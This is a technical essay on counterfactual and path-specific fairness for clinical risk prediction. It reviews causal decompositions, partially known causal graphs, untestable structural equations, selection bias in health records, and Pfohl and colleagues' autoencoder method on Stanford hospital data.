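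Nilforoshan and colleagues measure the value of an admission as the chance that the student will graduate, plus a bonus $\lambda \geq 0$ if the student belongs to an underrepresented group. If we apply this measure to the screening clinic, replacing graduation with finding a case of diabetes, the rule based on the index is worth $200 + 120\lambda$ and the counterfactually fair rule is worth $180 + 100\lambda$. The fair rule is therefore worse for every $\lambda$, even for people who care a great deal about reaching Black patients.

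A common reply to these objections is that race may influence a decision by some routes but not by others. The literature calls this path-specific fairness. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared an applicant is and the applicant's test score. A committee might accept the influence that passes through preparation but reject the influence that reaches the score by way of test coaching. To test for this, one recomputes the variables in causal order, using the changed race only along the forbidden path and the actual race everywhere else. With $\Pi$ for the set of forbidden paths, a decision $D$ is fair if

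$$E[D_{\Pi, A, a'} \mid W] = E[D \mid W]$$

where $D_{\Pi, A, a'}$ is the decision with race changed to $a'$ along those paths only, and $W$ is whatever information about the person one chooses to condition on. If the committee forbids every path and conditions on all the observed information, this becomes counterfactual fairness, stated for average decisions.

The clinic could use this approach if illness and a faulty meter both raised the index:

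$$G = U + 4A + 2A$$

Of the six points that race adds to the index, four come from living conditions and two from the meter. Diabetes depends on $U + 4A$, with a threshold of 92. A Black patient with an index of 95 has a $U$ of 89. Under strict counterfactual fairness, his score would be 89 and he would get no appointment. If the clinic permits the route through illness and blocks only the meter error, his score is 93 and he gets the appointment he needs. Another Black patient, with an index of 93, has a corrected score of 91 and no diabetes, so the clinic rightly gives him no appointment. But from the index alone, the clinic could at most learn that race adds six points in total. To divide them into four and two, it would need other data, such as a laboratory test without the error.

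Path-specific fairness avoids the objection that every route counts as unfair, but the theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues also applies to it, so the remaining restrictions will usually still make overall outcomes worse. How much weight the theorem deserves depends on what people value and how well the hospital measures it. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to influence a decision through a forbidden route may accept worse overall outcomes. If the outcome is a diagnosis of schizophrenia, the additional cases found under a policy may be misdiagnoses.

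### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A developer may want to know how much of a racial gap a route accounts for before permitting or blocking it. Causal researchers commonly divide the gap into three parts. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) define these parts in *Causal Fairness Analysis* for two values of the attribute, $a_0$ (here white) and $a_1$ (Black). $P(y_{a})$ is the probability of outcome $y$ if everyone's race were set to $a$. $W$ now stands for the mediators, and $W_{a_0}$ for the values they would take if race were set to $a_0$.

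The natural direct effect changes race but leaves the mediators as they would have been for a white patient:

$$NDE_{a_0, a_1}(y) = P(y_{a_1, W_{a_0}}) - P(y_{a_0})$$

The natural indirect effect holds race itself at $a_1$ and changes only the mediators, from their values under $a_1$ to their values under $a_0$:

$$NIE_{a_1, a_0}(y) = P(y_{a_1, W_{a_0}}) - P(y_{a_1})$$

A spurious effect is the part of an association that does not result from race at all. It compares setting race to $a$ with merely observing it:

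$$SE_{a}(y) = P(y_{a}) - P(y \mid a)$$

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these quantities add up to the observed gap:

$$P(y \mid a_1) - P(y \mid a_0) = NDE_{a_0, a_1}(y) - NIE_{a_1, a_0}(y) + SE_{a_0}(y) - SE_{a_1}(y)$$

The indirect effect is subtracted because it runs in the opposite direction, from Black to white. The hypothetical figures below, for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, illustrate the calculation.

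| Situation | Probability of diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Black patients as observed, $P(y \mid a_1)$ | 20% |
| White patients as observed, $P(y \mid a_0)$ | 12% |
| Everyone's race set to Black, $P(y_{a_1})$ | 19% |
| Everyone's race set to white, $P(y_{a_0})$ | 13% |
| Race set to Black, mediators as if white, $P(y_{a_1, W_{a_0}})$ | 17% |

The direct effect is 17 − 13 = 4 percentage points, which might reflect how clinicians interpret symptoms. The indirect effect is 17 − 19 = −2, and subtracting it adds two points to the gap. The spurious terms are 13 − 12 = 1 and 19 − 20 = −1, and their difference adds another two. These three contributions sum to the observed gap of eight points.

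An observed gap alone is not enough to determine how much each causal pathway contributes to it. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. They give two models that both produce exactly this gap. In one, admission depends only on the department, and women apply more often to departments that reject more people. In the other, the university ignores the department and favours men.

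Even a correct division can hide unfairness, because these effects are averages and opposite effects can cancel, as they did in Loftus and colleagues' binary predictor. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of sex is zero.

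### Four groups of variables

To calculate these effects, one still needs a graph. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that makes it unnecessary to draw every arrow. It sorts the variables into four groups:

- the sensitive attribute $A$
- the confounders $Z$, which the attribute does not influence
- the mediators $W$, which it may influence
- the outcome $Y$

Confounders may influence mediators and the outcome, and mediators may influence the outcome. The causal arrows among the confounders, or among the mediators, can remain unknown. For a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and earlier offences and the severity of the charge as mediators.

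Sorting variables into groups saves a great deal of work when a record has a thousand of them, and if the template is correct, one can estimate the three average effects without specifying the structural equations. The template requires that the groups share no hidden common causes, except for those shared by the attribute and the confounders. Clinical data can easily violate this assumption. If living alone makes patients more likely to miss prescriptions and to return to hospital, and the record does not show who lives alone, it is a hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome. A developer would mistake part of its influence for an effect of the missed prescriptions, and the estimated indirect effect of race could be wrong. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss ways to relax the assumption, but sorting variables into groups is not enough to confirm it.

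Kashyap and colleagues adapt the template to health records. Their mediators are the contents of the clinical record, including diagnoses, medications, procedures and laboratory tests. Their confounders are other demographic variables, illnesses already known at the start of a visit, and use of health care, measured as visits per year. They say this mapping removes the need for expert knowledge of the causes at work in each disease.

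The number of visits is a doubtful confounder. By definition, race must not influence a confounder, but the same paper explains that people use care to different degrees because they have unequal access to it and unequal trust in it. If a Black patient stays away because clinics have treated Black patients badly, race has influenced the number of visits, which makes that number a mediator.

Whether visits are treated as a mediator or a confounder can change the result of an audit. In the earlier clinic example, white patients made ten visits a year on average and Black patients seven. Suppose each visit adds one percentage point to the chance of a kidney disease diagnosis, and race has no direct effect on the diagnosis. Doctors then diagnose 10% of white patients and 7% of Black patients. If visits are a mediator, changing a white patient's race to Black removes three visits on average, and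 the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap. If visits are a confounder, changing race leaves the number of visits the same, so race has no effect on the diagnosis and the whole gap is spurious. From the same data, an auditor who looks only for direct and indirect effects will find a three-point disparity in the first case and none in the second.

Kashyap and colleagues treat visits as a confounder because they use them as a stand-in for social conditions that they regard as common causes of race and the use of care, such as a history that shaped both who counts as Black and where clinics are located. They do not assume that the spurious effect is harmless, and they let developers reduce it. But a patient's own experience of discrimination comes after race in the causal order, and using visits as a stand-in for earlier history does not change that. Visits may also be partly a consequence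 of the record, since a new diagnosis usually leads to more appointments, but the template has no arrow from mediators back to confounders.

Other variables are also hard to place. Illnesses known at the start of a visit may result from living conditions that race affects. Zip code, which Plečko and Bareinboim give as an example of a confounder, is a mediator when discrimination limits people's choice of home. A hospital could calculate the effects under each defensible placement and publish all the results, which would at least show how much they depend on the placement.

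### When the graph is only partly known

Some researchers try to learn the graph from data instead of drawing it. According to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025), ten variables already allow $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ different graphs without loops. Causal discovery algorithms narrow these down by checking which variables become independent when others are held fixed, but usually several graphs remain. If distance to the clinic and the number of recorded diagnoses are correlated, but not among patients with the same number of visits, then distance may affect visits and visits may affect diagnoses. The data would fit equally well if both arrows were reversed, or if visits affected both distance and diagnoses. The algorithm therefore returns a graph in which some lines have no arrowheads. Common sense can add a few, since the number of visits does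 not affect how far away the clinic is.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) show how to sort the variables in a partially known causal graph into definite descendants of the sensitive attribute, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which are descendants in only some of the graphs that remain possible. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is true. If no other variable in the graph causes the attribute, which is a reasonable assumption for sex, every variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant, even if the directions of some other edges are still unknown.

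The method loses more accuracy when the sensitive attribute has more descendants. Zuo and colleagues tested it on the records of 395 students with 32 attributes each, and found that sex influenced only four of the variables used for prediction: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping these and sex raised the prediction error only from 3.49 to 3.51. They also generated random graphs of 10 to 40 variables. With ten variables, the average error rose from 0.62 when the predictor used everything to 1.14 when it used only definite non-descendants. In about ten of every hundred graphs, almost every variable was a descendant of the sensitive attribute, which they say caused the extreme errors. A health record is much more like those graphs than like the student data.

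In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026), Su, Tan and colleagues keep the attribute's descendants, arguing that discarding them makes predictions much less useful. They show that a counterfactual prediction can be calculated from the data if the facts it conditions on include no possible descendants of the attribute. This condition will rarely hold in a hospital, because counterfactual fairness conditions on the patient's entire record. When it doesn't hold, they calculate the lowest and highest values the unfairness could have under the remaining graphs, then adjust the predictions to keep even the worst case small.

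The bounds can be wide. In a simulation with twenty variables, Su and colleagues conditioned on two, which gave four kinds of person. The bounds always contained the true unfairness, but for three of the four kinds they also included zero, so an auditor could not have told whether the attribute raised or lowered the prediction. The number of combinations to check doubles with each possible descendant among the facts about the person, from 1,024 for ten to more than a million for twenty. The real datasets in the study had 7 to 12 variables, and none contained patient records. No true graph was available for these datasets, so Su and colleagues randomly picked one that the algorithm had not ruled out and measured fairness against it. This tests whether the method works when arrowheads are missing, but it cannot reveal an error in the graph the algorithm learned.

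Valério and colleagues measure how much an audit depends on the causal graph. They run a causal discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of the data, fit equations to each resulting graph, and count how many of a model's predictions would change if the sensitive attribute changed. The user can require some variables to come before others or forbid particular arrows.

Their simulation had an attribute $A$ and two other variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. With no prior knowledge, on average 21% of a logistic regression's negative predictions would have become positive had $A$ been 1 rather than 0, but the figure ranged from 0 to 60% across the graphs. When they specified that $A$ comes before the other variables, the average rose to 58%, with a range of 50% to 67%. When they instead forbade an arrow from $A$ to $X_1$, the average was 0.4%, with a range of 0 to 7%. The same data therefore gave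 strong evidence of unfairness under the first restriction and strong evidence of fairness under the second. The narrow ranges reflect how well the data determine the graph once one accepts a restriction, not whether the restriction is true.

These methods assume that the data contain no hidden common causes, and that how people entered the dataset has not distorted the relationships between variables. The second assumption is doubtful for health records, because they cover only people who came for care. A hospital could use the dates in its records to rule out many causal arrows, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. But a date shows when a doctor recorded a disease, which may be years after it began, and the delay may depend on race.

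## Why data cannot settle which structural equations are right

A hospital with a complete and correct causal graph would still have to choose an equation for each variable, and more data would not show which equations are right. When Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, they acknowledged that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable even with interventional data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments.

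Data can still rule some models out. An additive error model assumes that the error terms are independent of race, so a score that uses only those terms should have the same distribution in every racial group. If it doesn't, the model is wrong. Kusner and colleagues advise modellers to run such checks and to treat any model that passes as a conjecture, which they may have to revise once someone measures a previously hidden variable.

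### A coin toss that fits two models

Imagine a screening test that is positive ($X = 1$) for half of all patients, whatever their race. Let $U$ be a fair coin toss for each patient, 0 or 1, independent of race. In a no-effect model, race plays no part in the result:

$$X = U$$

In a reversal model, race determines which side of the coin counts as positive:

$$X = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } A = 0 \\ 1 - U & \text{if } A = 1 \end{cases}$$

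| Race $A$ | Coin $U$ | Result in the no-effect model | Result in the reversal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under either model, half of each group tests positive. Even if researchers could assign race at random, half of each group would still test positive, so an experiment could not distinguish the models. Only the same patient's results under both races could do that, and nobody can observe both.

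Yet the models imply opposite conclusions about fairness. If the hospital uses the test result as its score, $\hat{Y} = X$, the score is counterfactually fair in the no-effect model, but in the reversal model every patient would have received the opposite score had their race been different. The hospital could instead use $X$ for white patients and $1 - X$ for Black patients. That score equals $U$ in the reversal model and is therefore fair there, but it is unfair to every patient under the no-effect model.

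No useful score is fair in both models. Let $f(x, a)$ be the score for a patient with test result $x$ and race $a$. Fairness in the no-effect model requires $f(0,0) = f(0,1)$ and $f(1,0) = f(1,1)$. Fairness in the reversal model requires $f(0,0) = f(1,1)$ and $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. Together, these conditions make all four scores equal, so the hospital would have to ignore the test.

A complete reversal is far-fetched, but the data are also consistent with any mixture of the two models. Race might change some patients' results from negative to positive and an equal number from positive to negative, for instance because some doctors are too quick to suspect a disease in Black patients and others are too slow. The share of patients whose result depends on race could be anything from 0% to 100%.

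It would not help to require only that race not change the average score, because $\hat{Y} = X$ meets that condition in both models. A hospital could add that it does not believe opposite effects cancel out in its average, but Kusner and colleagues call this "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

### Additive errors and ranks

The same ambiguity arises with equations that a statistician might really use. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes a fictitious randomized trial in which patients receive a dose $t$ between 0 and 10. Average health at each dose is

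$$m(t) = 10 \sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{14}\right)$$

and individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. Alice receives a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. At a dose of 6 the average is 9.7. The trial therefore shows that the higher dose improves health by 1.9 points on average, but not what it would have done for Alice.

Three models imply exactly the same trial results but different counterfactual scores for Alice. With the additive equation $Y = m(T) + U$, she stays 2.8 points below the average, so her score would have been 6.9. De Lara also considers an equation that reverses the sign of $U$ for doses above 5, which would have put Alice 2.8 points above the average, at 12.6. A third model makes a patient's results at the two doses only partly correlated, which gives Alice a range of possible scores centred on about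 8.0.

Most people would probably choose 6.9, and De Lara objects that the additive equation makes this choice implicitly. Anyone who uses an additive equation assumes that people keep their rank, so a patient who does worse than most at one dose would also do worse than most at the other. Both of the earlier clinic-visit equations rely on the same assumption about race. Even a dataset large enough to show which of them fits better would not show whether a Black patient who visits less than most Black patients would also have visited less than most white patients had he been white.

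*Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains that researchers can never observe a person's noise under two different interventions, so any claim about how the two values relate is untestable in principle. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal analysis should therefore stop at the effects of interventions. De Lara prefers to keep counterfactuals, because individual fairness depends on them, but to separate them from what data can show. An analyst would first estimate the effects of interventions and then state, as an explicit choice, how a person's outcomes in different worlds are related. A hospital's critics could then see that choice, although it would still be untestable.

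### Common causes of race and health

In the coin and dose examples, the attribute or treatment shares no cause with the background variable. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded in this way, but the assumption is hard to defend for race. Ancestry influences both how others classify a person and which gene variants that person carries. Parents' income, education and neighbourhood are correlated with a child's race and affect the child's health for decades.

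In an invented example, growing up poor adds ten points to a patient's blood pressure and race itself adds nothing. At one clinic, 60% of Black patients and 20% of white patients grew up poor, so average blood pressure is four points higher among Black patients. A developer whose model omits childhood poverty will attribute the four points to race and subtract them from every Black patient's reading. A Black patient with a reading of 140 gets a corrected reading of 136. If he were white and had the same childhood, his reading would still be 140 and nothing would be subtracted, so the correction creates a four-point racial difference.

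Including childhood poverty in the graph avoids this error, but poverty is then not a descendant of race. The score can therefore use it freely under Lemma 1, even if the parents were poor because of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar case, the race of a patient's mother, and reply that the causes of a sensitive attribute should normally be treated as sensitive too. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object that this moves the problem back a generation, since the parents' race is associated with the circumstances of their own families.

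### How patients get into the record

Sex at birth is much closer to random than race, but the people in a dataset may still not resemble the two arms of a randomized trial. Fawkes and colleagues show that the usual models assume they do. If the noise variables are independent of one another and the sensitive attribute shares no causes with other variables, then

$$X(a) \perp A$$

for every value $a$. Here $X(a)$ is the record a person would have if the attribute were set to $a$, and the symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Statisticians call this condition ignorability. It implies that if the men in a dataset had been born female, their records as a group would look just like those of the women in the dataset.

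In a drug trial, random assignment justifies this assumption. In the law school data, it means that every man who applied would still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied had he been born female. Fawkes and colleagues imagine the same data from the 1950s, when most men at college probably would not have gone had they been women. They also describe an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but the model treats the applicant as average for people without the disability.

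Hospital data also cover a selected group of people. Suppose a town has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black residents with a certain disease, and each case is equally likely to be mild or severe, regardless of race. All the white residents go to hospital, but the Black residents go only if their case is severe, perhaps because of the cost.

| Group | Residents with the disease | Severe cases in the town | Patients in the hospital | Severe cases in the hospital |
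|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Black | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the town, severity is independent of race. In the hospital, half of the white patients and all of the Black patients have severe disease. Severity is a background variable that race does not cause, so Lemma 1 lets a score use it, even though severity helps predict race in the hospital's data, where every patient with mild disease is white.

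A developer who sees only the hospital's data and assumes independent noise has to explain the difference as an effect of race. The resulting model implies that many of the severely ill Black patients would have had mild disease if they had been white, when they would have been just as ill.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity in the dataset. They argue that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, demographic parity is all the predictor achieves. In the example, this makes the score useless. If the record contains only race and severity, all Black patients have the same record, so they receive the same score. Demographic parity then requires the hospital to give every white patient that score too, whether their illness is mild or severe.

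They also derive an exact condition for when selection does no damage. Let $q_a$ be the share of group $a$ that is in the dataset. For a person in group $a$ with record $x$, let $r_a(x)$ be the chance of being in the dataset, and $r_{a'}(x)$ what that chance would have been had the attribute been $a'$. Starting from a population where ignorability holds, a model with independent noise can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if

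$$\frac{r_a(x)}{q_a} = \frac{r_{a'}(x)}{q_{a'}}$$

for every record $x$ found in group $a$. Each side compares a person's chance of entering the dataset with the average chance in a group. For a white resident with severe disease, the left side is $1/1 = 1$. Had this resident been Black, the chance of coming to hospital would still have been 1, but the average for Black residents is 0.5, so the right side is 2.

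A census meets the condition because it includes everyone, and a random sample also meets it. In any other dataset, the effects of selection have to cancel exactly, which Fawkes and colleagues consider hard to argue for in practice. Health records are neither a census nor a random sample, since people enter them by falling ill, seeking care and being able to get it.

Selection sometimes leaves evidence that can refute a model. No model with independent noise is right if some kind of person in group $a$ enters the dataset with a probability above

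$$\frac{q_a}{q_{a'}}$$

Fawkes and colleagues apply this test to Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 United States census that researchers often use to study fairness. Its compilers kept only people who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. The threshold for women is 0.475, but a woman in the census who met the rules was certain to be included, so no such model can give the right counterfactuals. Passing the test would not show that a model is right. To run the test, a hospital would also need information about people who never came, which its records do not contain.

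Comparing only people who would have entered the dataset in either world would be correct in the town, where these people are the severely ill. But Fawkes and colleagues point out that in general nobody can tell who they are, just as a drug trial cannot show which patients would have survived under both treatments.

They apply their theorems to sex at birth but not to race, because they consider the comparison with a randomized trial implausible for race even in the whole population. None of their datasets is clinical. The problem also affects path-specific fairness, since the usual methods for estimating the effect along a chosen path also rely on independent noise.

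### Testing a prediction against several models

If experts disagree about the equations, a developer can look for a score that is nearly fair under all of their models. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, relax the definition for this purpose. Where a model determines the counterfactual record exactly, they require

$$|f(x_{A \leftarrow a}, a) - f(x_{A \leftarrow a'}, a')| \leq \varepsilon$$

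so the score may change by at most $\varepsilon$ when the attribute changes. Where the model gives a range of counterfactual records, the limit must hold with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. During training, the developer adds a penalty for every change above $\varepsilon$ in any of the models, and increases its weight until the predictions meet the limit.

Russell and colleagues concede that with enough models, only a constant score is exactly fair in all of them. In the coin example, two models are enough to force a constant score. Allowing a tolerance helps little. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the scores of patients with positive and negative tests can differ by at most 0.10. Russell and colleagues do not average over models weighted by probability, because an averaged prediction could be unfair to a particular person in every model and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

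They tested the method on law school data and on data about whether defendants reoffend, using two models for each. On the reoffending data, their predictor clearly beat a constant one even under strict limits, and its accuracy approached that of an unconstrained model as they loosened the limits. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* reports a much worse result for a version of the method on the same kind of reoffending data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who did not, was 0.500, no better than a constant guess. Logistic regression with all features reached 0.660. Requiring fairness under two models can therefore remove all of the useful information from the predictions, depending on the models and on how a developer sets the limits.

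A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the method, objected that it still needs a finite list of known candidate models. For a health record, this means writing and fitting equations for thousands of variables for each candidate. The extra computation per model is manageable, but the method does not reduce the work of building one.

### Measuring the damage from hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong a single model would have to be before its conclusion failed. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to hidden common causes of two features. For example, if anxious patients both visit more often and report more symptoms, a model that omits anxiety will overestimate how many diagnoses each extra visit produces. It will then miscalculate how many diagnoses a Black patient would have had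 if they had been white and had visited more often as a result.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit an additive model that assumes independent errors, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on its residuals.
2. Refit the model with a chosen correlation $p$ between the errors, and treat this version as the truth.
3. Use it to compute each person's counterfactual record, and pass that record through the original predictor.
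4. Average the squared difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions.

A developer can repeat this for larger values of $p$ to find the level of hidden confounding at which the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether that level is plausible. The developer usually cannot determine the true value of $p$ from the data.

In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small positive correlations between the errors in grades and entrance scores, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early rise came from a slight misfit of the model and the late rise from numerical instability. They report that unfairness always stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those predictors used race. But they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the distance of their predictions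 from those of the fair predictor, which weakens the comparison.

With two features, one can try many values of $p$. With more, every pair of features needs its own correlation. Trying ten values for each pair takes 1,000 combinations for three features and $10^{45}$ for ten. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use gradient-based optimization to search for the worst combination. They demonstrate it on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, their managers and the organization. The search may miss the worst combination, so the true maximum could be higher than the reported one.

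The constraints also tighten as features are added. If one feature shares a hidden cause with each of the others, but the others share none with one another, the correlations these causes produce cannot all exceed $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ features. That limit is 0.71 for three features and 0.03 for a thousand, so the same confounding figure means something quite different in a record with many features than in one with few.

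Kilbertus and colleagues treat race itself as unconfounded, although they say they do this only to simplify the presentation. Their additive equations also assume that people keep their ranks. Their analysis therefore covers hidden causes shared by two entries in the record, but not the ambiguity in the coin example.

### How much bounds can show

Kusner and colleagues mention bounds as another option. Instead of choosing one model, an analyst calculates the lowest and highest values that all the admissible models allow. For a single test with two possible results this is simple, provided that race is unconfounded. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of white and Black patients who test positive. The share of people whose result would depend on their race is then at least

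$$|p_1 - p_0|$$

and at most

$$\min(p_0 + p_1,\ 2 - p_0 - p_1)$$

In the coin example both shares are 50%, so the bounds are 0 and 100%, the widest possible. If 30% of white and 40% of Black patients test positive, the bounds are 10% and 70%. They are narrower for a rare result. With shares of 1% and 2%, race makes a difference for between 1% and 3% of people. But the bounds remain wide for the Black patients who test positive, who are the ones a hospital would want to know about. At least half of them, and possibly all, would have tested negative had they been white.

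Analysts can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, such as that being Black never turns a positive result negative. That assumption is counterfactual, and no data can confirm it. The calculation is also hard to extend to a full patient record, because the number of possible combinations of results doubles with every test.

### Methods that avoid most of the equations

Two approaches can handle many more variables because they don't need an equation for each one. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* trains three neural networks together. An encoder compresses the record into a shorter representation. One predictor uses only this representation, and the other also receives the sensitive attributes. The encoder learns to keep the outcome predictable and the gap between the two predictors small, so that knowing a person's race or sex adds little to the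 prediction.

A method that learns only from data requires no causal graph, but it cannot guarantee counterfactual fairness. The no-effect and reversal models produce identical data, so the method will produce the same score under both, and any score that depends on the test is unfair under at least one. Generative models that learn from health records have the same limit. Kusner and colleagues had already criticized an earlier method of this type on similar grounds, arguing that any claim to have extracted a "fair" component from data needs counterfactual assumptions.

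The 2023 paper measures other kinds of fairness because it has no true counterfactuals to check against. On the law school data, its method scored 0.009 on a statistical distance where lower is fairer, while a linear regression on all features scored 0.522. Its prediction error was higher than the regression's, at 0.900 compared with 0.870. But a model that simply omitted race and sex also scored 0.009, although it predicted much less accurately. Omitting race does not in general make a prediction counterfactually fair, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence of counterfactual fairness.

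The other approach, the 2026 reformulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, redraws all the noise except a latent variable such as need for care. If the coin in the screening example is mere noise, each patient gets a new fair toss in either world. The test result then has the same distribution whatever the patient's race, so the score $\hat{Y} = X$ is fair under both models and the dispute disappears. However, the counterfactual no longer describes what would have happened to this patient with everything else the same, because a new draw can change the result even if race does not change.

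The method scales well with the number of variables the original predictor uses, because the adjustment needs only the predictor's output, the sensitive attribute and the latent variable. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining unfairness has an upper limit that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of people, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many people. They treat the latent variable as a single number and divide its range into intervals, each of which must contain enough people from every group. Several latent variables would multiply the number of intervals and leave fewer patients in each.

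The guarantee also requires that the latent variable have a known formula and be independent of the sensitive attribute. If the coin stands for a patient's need for care, the original ambiguity returns, because need could equal $X$ for everyone, or $X$ for white patients and $1 - X$ for Black patients. Both formulas make need independent of race and fit the data equally well, so the hospital must still decide which one measures need. In the town where Black residents come to hospital only when severely ill, need is not independent of race among the patients, so the independence requirement fails.

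## Two attempts on high-dimensional health records

Researchers have tried to use counterfactuals on health records far larger than the law school or census data. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) replaced the structural equations with a trained neural network. Kashyap and colleagues later tried a less ambitious method, estimating average effects along causal paths without reconstructing any patient's counterfactual record.

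### A criterion that allows for real differences in outcome

Pfohl and colleagues used Stanford hospital records, as they stood at 11:59 p.m. on the day of admission, to predict whether a patient would stay at least seven days and whether the patient would die in hospital. They assumed that errors in either direction harm the patient, since an underestimate can leave a disease untreated and an overestimate can lead to unnecessary treatment. On this view, a perfectly accurate prediction is best for everybody, and a definition of fairness should not rule it out, as counterfactual fairness does whenever race affects the outcome.

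Pfohl and colleagues therefore proposed individual equalized counterfactual odds, which carries equalized odds over from groups to individuals:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = s \mid A = a, X = x, Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = s \mid A = a, X = x, Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y)$$

This must hold for every value $s$ of the prediction and every value $y$ of the outcome. Unlike the original definition, each side also conditions on the outcome in the same world as its prediction. This means a patient's race must not change the prediction if it would not have changed the outcome.

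In the diabetes screening clinic, a Black patient with a susceptibility of 90 had diabetes but would not have had it if he had been white. The new criterion places no requirement on his treatment, because race changed his outcome. A Black patient with a susceptibility of 95 would have had diabetes either way, so the criterion requires that his race not affect whether he gets an appointment. The rule based on the blood sugar index satisfies the criterion, and the clinic can reach all 200 patients with diabetes.

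Like Beigang's test, the criterion treats the recorded outcome as correct, so a prediction can satisfy it and still repeat the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination may have corrupted the labels, and that their view of benefit ignores a hospital's limited capacity to act on predictions. The criterion also requires the outcome the patient would have had as a member of another group, which is another quantity nobody can observe.

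### A neural network in place of the equations

The study covered 129,633 adults, each with one hospital admission since 2010 that lasted more than 24 hours. Their records listed 70,391 as white and 5,202 as Black. Nearly every feature was binary, showing whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, prescription, test order or type of visit appeared in the patient's earlier history. Counting demographic variables, there were 368,117 features. They did not include clinical notes or numerical test results.

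There are too many structural equations to write by hand, so Pfohl and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a patient's record and race into a probability distribution over 128 numbers, which serve as the background variables $U$. The decoder takes 128 such numbers and a race, and returns a probability for every entry in the record and for the outcome. The encoder performs the abduction step, giving the decoder a different race is the action step, and the decoder's output is the prediction.

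The assumed causal model is very simple:

$$u \sim \text{Normal}(0, I), \qquad a \sim \text{Categorical}(\pi)$$

$$X \perp Y \mid (U, A)$$

Here $\pi$ holds the share of patients in each group. $U$ and $A$ both have arrows to the record $X$ and the outcome $Y$, and there are no other arrows. The last line means that the record and the outcome are independent among patients with the same $U$ and race. A prescription in the record therefore has no effect of its own on whether the patient survives, and any link between the two comes from $U$ or race. The decoder also treats the entries in the record as independent given $U$ and race, so a diagnosis of kidney failure and an order for dialysis are related only through the 128 numbers and race.

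The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the record and the outcome. Training also penalizes departures of the latent numbers $U$ from a normal distribution, both among all patients and within each racial group, which pushes $U$ towards independence from race. The assumption that $U$ is independent of race fails in the town where Black residents go to hospital only when they are severely ill, and the autoencoder would have to represent part of the racial difference in severity as an effect of race.

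With the generator in place, Pfohl and colleagues train a predictor $h$ by minimizing this loss for each patient:

$$\mathcal{L} = J(h(x, a), y) + \lambda_{CF} \sum_{a' \neq a} J(h(x_{a'}, a'), y_{a'}) + \lambda_{CLP} \sum_{a' \neq a} \mathbb{1}[y = y_{a'}]\,\big(\text{logit}\, h(x_{a'}, a') - \text{logit}\, h(x, a)\big)^2$$

$J$ measures the prediction error, and $x_{a'}$ and $y_{a'}$ are the record and outcome the generator produces for the patient under race $a'$. The loss adds the error for the actual patient, the error for the patient's counterfactual versions, and a pairing penalty for differences between the actual and counterfactual scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y = y_{a'}]$ sets the penalty to zero when the two outcomes differ. $\lambda_{CF}$ and $\lambda_{CLP}$ weight the counterfactual error and the pairing penalty, respectively.

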